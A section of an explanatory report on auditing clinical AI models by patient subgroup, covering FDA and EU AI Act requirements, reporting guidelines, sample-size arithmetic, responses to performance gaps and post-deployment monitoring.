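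The best-known problem is that polygenic scores, most of which come from studies of people with European ancestry, usually predict less well in other populations. One reason is that many of the variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit with a nearby disease-causing variant, and the strength of that link differs between populations. Accuracy can also change with age and sex within a single population. A person's variants are fixed at birth, while the effects of smoking, diet, hormones and other illnesses build up over a lifetime, so inherited risk may explain more of the difference between people at 50 than at 80.

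The average polygenic score can also differ between populations simply because some variants are more common in one than in another. Suppose a clinic's threshold flags the top 10% of scores in the population used to develop the score. In a population whose scores have the same spread but average half a standard deviation higher, that threshold would flag about 22% of people, even if their true risk is no greater. The AUC within each population would not reveal this error, so an audit of a polygenic score, or of a model that uses one as an input, also needs to check calibration in each ancestry group.

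## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask of an audit

Regulatory documents and reporting guidelines increasingly call for developers to show how a clinical AI model performs in different groups of patients. They usually mention age and sex but give much less guidance on how many cases each group needs or how to handle multiple comparisons. None of the main ones routinely requires results by genotype.

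### The FDA's draft guidance

The most detailed regulatory text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published in January 2025 that describes what a company should submit when it applies to sell an AI medical device in the United States. The FDA placed the final version in its second tier of priorities in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the following twelve months, so the guidance was still a draft then. The final version will also contain recommendations rather than legal requirements.

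The FDA recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and the equipment that collected the data. Every estimate should have a confidence interval. If the device can run at several thresholds, the company should give subgroup results at each one, which would expose a gap like the one between men and women in the acromegaly study.

Before the study, the company should choose its subgroups and state how it will handle multiple comparisons, using a method of its choice. If it claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup, the study needs enough patients to support that claim statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup". A company that doubts its model works well in older women can therefore avoid the stricter sample-size requirement by making no claim about them.

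The draft includes a fictional application for a device that reads ECGs to screen for "Disease X". The study has 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease. For the study to succeed, the lower limits of the 95% intervals must be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. Both criteria apply to all patients together, so the device could meet them and still perform poorly in a subgroup.

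About 19% of the patients are 80 or older. If the disease is equally common at every age, 950 of the cases are in this group. A device that detected 84% of cases in younger patients but only 43% in that group would still meet both criteria. Reviewers would see the problem in the subgroup results, but the example has no rule that would make the study fail because of it.

The same study would include about 75 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, perhaps 15 of whom would have the disease. If the device detected 13 of them, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 62% to 96%. The company and its reviewers decide whether 15 cases is a "reasonable number".

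Genotype does not appear in the draft's lists of subgroups, but the FDA also asks for analysis by "other relevant confounding factors" that may affect performance. APOE ε4 status would be a reasonable choice for a model like GRAD, which uses it as an input. If a study has no demographic information, the company should explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk. A developer without genotype data could usefully do the same.

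### Who is in the data, and who drops out

The FDA wants test data that represent the patients who will use the device. It suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and says that test data should generally come from sites not used in development. Three sites could still supply very few people over 80 or with two copies of ε4, so an auditor needs to check the number of cases in each subgroup as well as the number of sites.

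Results can also leave out patients who entered the study. Some devices have a quality check that rejects poor images, and the FDA warns that the rejected images may be the difficult ones. The agency recommends reporting how many images the check rejects and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

This matters for subgroups because rejection rates can differ between them. Suppose a device rejects images from 5% of younger cases and 20% of older cases, and detects 90% of the rest in both groups. The usual calculation leaves out rejected cases and gives a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. Counting rejected cases as misses gives 85.5% in the younger group and 72% in the older group.

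The draft also includes a suggested model card, a short summary of a device for doctors and patients. The card has space for accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases and groups that were scarce in the data. It is optional and does not specifically list a table of subgroup results. The FDA does recommend including those results in the device's labeling, so a hospital can look for them there.

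Two older FDA guidance documents cover device studies in general, one on differences by sex and the other on differences by age, race and ethnicity. Both encourage companies to recruit a representative mix of patients, plan how they will look for differences, and report results by group. They were written for treatments as well as tests, so they give little help with AI problems such as using one threshold for all groups.

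The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice in January 2025. The principles call for representative data, independent test sets, clear information for users and monitoring after release. They give regulators in different countries a common starting point, but are too general for an auditor to use in deciding whether 20 cases in a subgroup are enough.

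### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further by putting its requirements into law, although those that matter most for medical devices do not apply yet. The AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk because EU law requires an outside body to assess most such devices before sale.

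Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are sufficiently representative of the people concerned and to look for biases that could affect their health or lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe performance in specific groups "when appropriate". The Act does not set a minimum number of cases or prescribe a correction for multiple comparisons.

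*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. A device already on the market before the date that applies to it can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

Two other uncertainties affect medical devices. The European Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

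EU privacy law complicates audits by genotype because it treats genetic data and ethnicity, but not age or sex, as special categories of personal data with extra restrictions. The amended Act lets developers use special-category data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

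These conditions protect patients, but they could make rare genotypes even harder to study. Several hospitals may need to pool their records to find enough people with two copies of ε4, which this legal basis does not allow. They could instead use another legal basis, such as one for scientific research, or calculate results locally and share only the totals. The European Union extended the permission to hospitals that use high-risk systems, but did not require them to audit those systems in this way.

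### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include in a published study, and journals often require authors to follow them. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main one for prediction models. Under its 27 items, authors should report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups as well as overall, justify the size of the study, and explain whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups.

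*The STARD-AI reporting guideline* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It updates an earlier guideline with 18 new or changed items, including items on the dataset and on algorithmic bias. It keeps the earlier requirements to explain the intended sample size and to distinguish planned analyses of how accuracy varies from exploratory ones. This distinction helps readers judge how seriously to take a striking subgroup result.

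Neither guideline sets a minimum number of cases for a subgroup, so readers need the counts as well as the intervals. In the trigeminal neuralgia study, for example, there were only three failed operations among men.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the STANDING Together recommendations, which apply earlier in a model's life. People who build a dataset should document who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded personal characteristics. People who use it should decide which groups are at risk of harm in their setting and check the model's performance in those groups. A developer could therefore include ε4 carriers in an audit of a dementia model without making genotype a standard subgroup for every model.

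*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader set of 30 recommendations for trustworthy medical AI. It recommends that developers identify possible sources of bias at the start, collect data on the characteristics needed to study them, and evaluate fairness. It also recommends that they test the model in the local setting and audit it periodically.

| Document | Subgroup results | Number of patients | Multiple comparisons |
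|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | By sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity, site and equipment | Enough to support any claim, otherwise "reasonable numbers" | Plan in advance, with no set method |
| EU AI Act | For specific groups "when appropriate" | Data "sufficiently representative" | No rule |
| TRIPOD+AI | For key subgroups, with intervals | Justify the size of the study | No specific item |
| STARD-AI | Planned and exploratory analyses reported separately | Explain the intended size | No set method |

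### The medical algorithmic audit

The medical algorithmic audit that Liu and colleagues described in 2022 is closer to a set of working instructions. It has six stages:

1. Scoping. The team defines what the model is for and what harm its errors could cause.
2. Mapping. The team follows the model through the clinic, from the data it receives to the decision it affects, and lists where things could go wrong.
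3. Collecting documents. This includes the model's specifications, its earlier test results and information about its training data.
4. Testing. The team reviews individual errors, measures performance in subgroups and tries inputs that might make the model fail.
5. Reflection. The team weighs the likelihood and severity of each failure and decides what to do about it.
6. Follow-up. The team records the changes and plans further monitoring.

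This audit differs from a table of results by age and sex because it includes a review of individual errors. The auditors in the hip fracture example used this review to find the patients with abnormal bones. It can produce false findings, so the patterns need testing in new patients.

### How often companies and researchers report subgroups

Public information about devices on the market falls well short of these recommendations. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 145 of those studies (29%) provided sex-specific data, and 117 (23%) addressed age subgroups.

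Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined 692 FDA-authorized devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. The public documents for 82% of the devices did not give the ages of the people studied, and the documents for only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. These reviews cover only public information, so a company may have given the FDA results that it did not publish. Unpublished results do not help a hospital decide whether to buy the device.

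The review of radiology products mentioned earlier found that published research is not much better. So a hospital that wants to know how a model performs in its own older patients will often have to measure it.

### An audit for a new population

Suppose a memory clinic wants to use a model developed elsewhere to predict amyloid. It can combine the guidance and the statistical methods in earlier sections into one audit protocol. The guidance is most helpful for deciding what to define and report, but the clinic needs the statistical literature to decide how much data is enough and what the results mean.

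| Step | From regulators and guidelines | From the statistical literature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | Patients, users, decision and reference standard | Expected prevalence in each subgroup |
| 2. Name primary subgroups | Age, sex and other groups relevant to the disease | A few comparisons, each with an acceptable margin |
| 3. Check the numbers | Representative data and a justified sample size | Case and non-case counts, and the minimum detectable gap |
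| 4. Fix the procedure | Model version, thresholds and analysis plan | Tests, intervals and correction chosen in advance |
| 5. Report the results | Every planned subgroup, with intervals | Counts, unpooled estimates and tests of the gaps |
| 6. Investigate causes | Error review and checks on the data | Calibration and weighted evaluation |
| 7. Confirm any gap | Independent test data | A single planned test in new patients |
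| 8. Act and monitor | Risk controls, labeling and a monitoring plan | Case counts over time and control of false alarms |

The clinic first writes down exactly which patients will have the test and what will happen after each result. It also decides whether to audit the model alone or together with the doctor who uses it. The FDA recommends studying the combination when a device supports a doctor's decision. If a model misses more cases in women than in men but doctors catch most of those misses, the gap between the sexes will be smaller for the model and doctor together than for the model alone. Doctors could also widen the gap by trusting the model too much.

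Subgroup definitions need the same care. In an FDA example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but it means sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in the other. For genotype, the clinic has to decide whether to compare carriers with non-carriers or to separate carriers with one copy of the variant from those with two, and how to handle patients who have no result.

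The third step may show that the planned audit is impossible. The Zhengzhou memory clinic, for example, had only 20 ε4 carriers without amyloid. To estimate a specificity of 90% in carriers with an interval 10 percentage points wide, an audit needs about 140 carriers without amyloid. With the same mix of patients, the clinic would have to test about 2,800 people, seven times as many as it had.

A clinic in that position can recruit extra carriers without amyloid, join with other clinics, or report that the specificity in carriers is too uncertain to judge. Dropping genotype from the plan would hide the problem. Reporting an imprecise result with its counts is more useful, because other clinics can combine it with theirs.

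In the fourth step, the clinic sets the threshold it will use and writes rules for inconclusive and unusable results. For GRAD, this includes counting the patients in each subgroup who get a PET scan, since a model with equal sensitivity in carriers and non-carriers could still lead to scans for many more carriers.

The clinic then runs the analysis once and publishes every planned comparison, including the uninteresting ones. If it finds a gap that matters, it checks the data before attributing the gap to the model, then tests for the gap again in patients whose data were not used to find it. If the possible harm is serious, the clinic should take precautions before the gap is confirmed. For example, a doctor can review every negative result in the affected subgroup during the second audit.

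### Responding to a confirmed gap

No document prescribes a response to a confirmed gap, and each of the options has a cost.

Recalibration is a natural choice when a model ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high or too low in one subgroup. It takes little work, but it can add error if the subgroup is small. For example, if the model predicts an average risk of 12% and 18 of 100 patients in the subgroup have the disease, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk is 11.7% to 26.7%, so the original predictions could be right on average. With 180 cases among 1,000 patients, the interval is 15.7% to 20.5%, and the case for correcting the predictions is much stronger. Adjusting the average risk does not improve the ranking within the subgroup.

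A separate threshold for a subgroup can raise sensitivity immediately, but it also produces more false positives. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in a subgroup where 5% of patients have the disease. If the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until sensitivity reaches 90% reduces specificity to 80%. Among 1,000 patients, the model would find 5 more cases and wrongly flag 95 more healthy people. This may be worthwhile if the next step for flagged patients is a cheap blood test, but not if it is surgery.

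If a threshold depends on genotype, every patient needs a genetic test before the clinic can interpret the score. Patients also learn something from an APOE result about their own and their relatives' risk of dementia, which they may not want to know.

Separate thresholds can also raise legal problems, since two patients with the same score would get different care because of their age or sex. In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibits health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support care decisions. The rule does not always ban these characteristics as inputs, so a hospital's medical reasons for a separate threshold would matter. A hospital should get legal advice before adopting one.

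There are also medical reasons for caution. Until 2021, the standard US equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. The adjustment was meant to make the estimates more accurate on average, but it could delay a Black patient's referral for a transplant. The choice between shared and separate thresholds should depend mainly on calibration, but also on what happens to patients after each decision.

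Restricting the model's use in a group protects those patients only if the alternative is better. Suppose the model detects 70% of cases in older women and 90% in everyone else. If doctors without the model would detect 60% of cases in older women, excluding them would miss 10 more of every 100 cases in this group. An audit should therefore compare the model with the care patients would otherwise receive, as well as with its performance in other groups.

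A warning in the labeling takes less effort and leaves the decision to the doctor. The FDA recommends that labeling describe known limitations, including those not serious enough to rule out using the device. A warning works only if the doctor reads it, knows whether the patient belongs to the group and can act on it. A warning such as "Missed 40 of 200 cancers in women over 75, so consider a second reading" is far more useful than "May be less accurate in older patients."

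Collecting more data and retraining may fix the underlying problem, especially when the model was trained on too few patients in the subgroup. It is also the slowest option, partly because the new version needs its own audit in every subgroup.

Changing a device may also require a regulator's permission. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a way to reduce the delay. A company includes its planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. A developer who expects weak results in a subgroup could plan to retrain the model on more patients from that subgroup. In the EU, a device already on the market would lose its exemption if its design changed significantly.

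### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes an audit can become less accurate later, for example if the clinic starts seeing older patients, a laboratory changes its equipment, or doctors use the model for people it was not designed for. The FDA encourages companies to plan for such changes, but generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices it clears as equivalent to an existing product. It may require one for new types of device, or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices.

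The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. In 2026, the EU dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template and instead told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. It is not yet known whether the template will include results by subgroup.

Small numbers limit monitoring even more than they limit the original audit, because cases arrive slowly. If a clinic tests 200 women over 80 each year and 5% have the disease, it sees 10 cases a year. If the model's sensitivity was 90% in the first year, it would have to fall to about 40% in the second for a comparison of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

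The clinic can detect some problems sooner by watching figures that do not depend on the true diagnosis. With the same 200 women a year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share flagged from 20% to 32%. It can also track average scores, missing inputs and rejected images in each subgroup. A change in these figures is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is getting worse, since the patients may have changed. When the two London breast screening services ran Google's AI in the background, the first sign of a problem was a high recall rate.

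A clinic that tests ten subgroups every month at the 5% level makes 120 comparisons a year and will get about six false alarms even if nothing changes. To reduce these, it can reserve formal tests for a few primary subgroups, combine several months of data for smaller subgroups, and set a stricter threshold for any alarm that would take the model out of use.

Verification bias can also affect monitoring if the clinic follows up only positive results. Giving the reference test to a random sample of unflagged patients in each subgroup solves this, but it is expensive. If 1% of a subgroup's unflagged patients have the disease, testing 300 of them would find about three missed cases. For a rare disease, linking the clinic's records to a cancer registry or to later hospital diagnoses may be the only affordable way to find missed cases.
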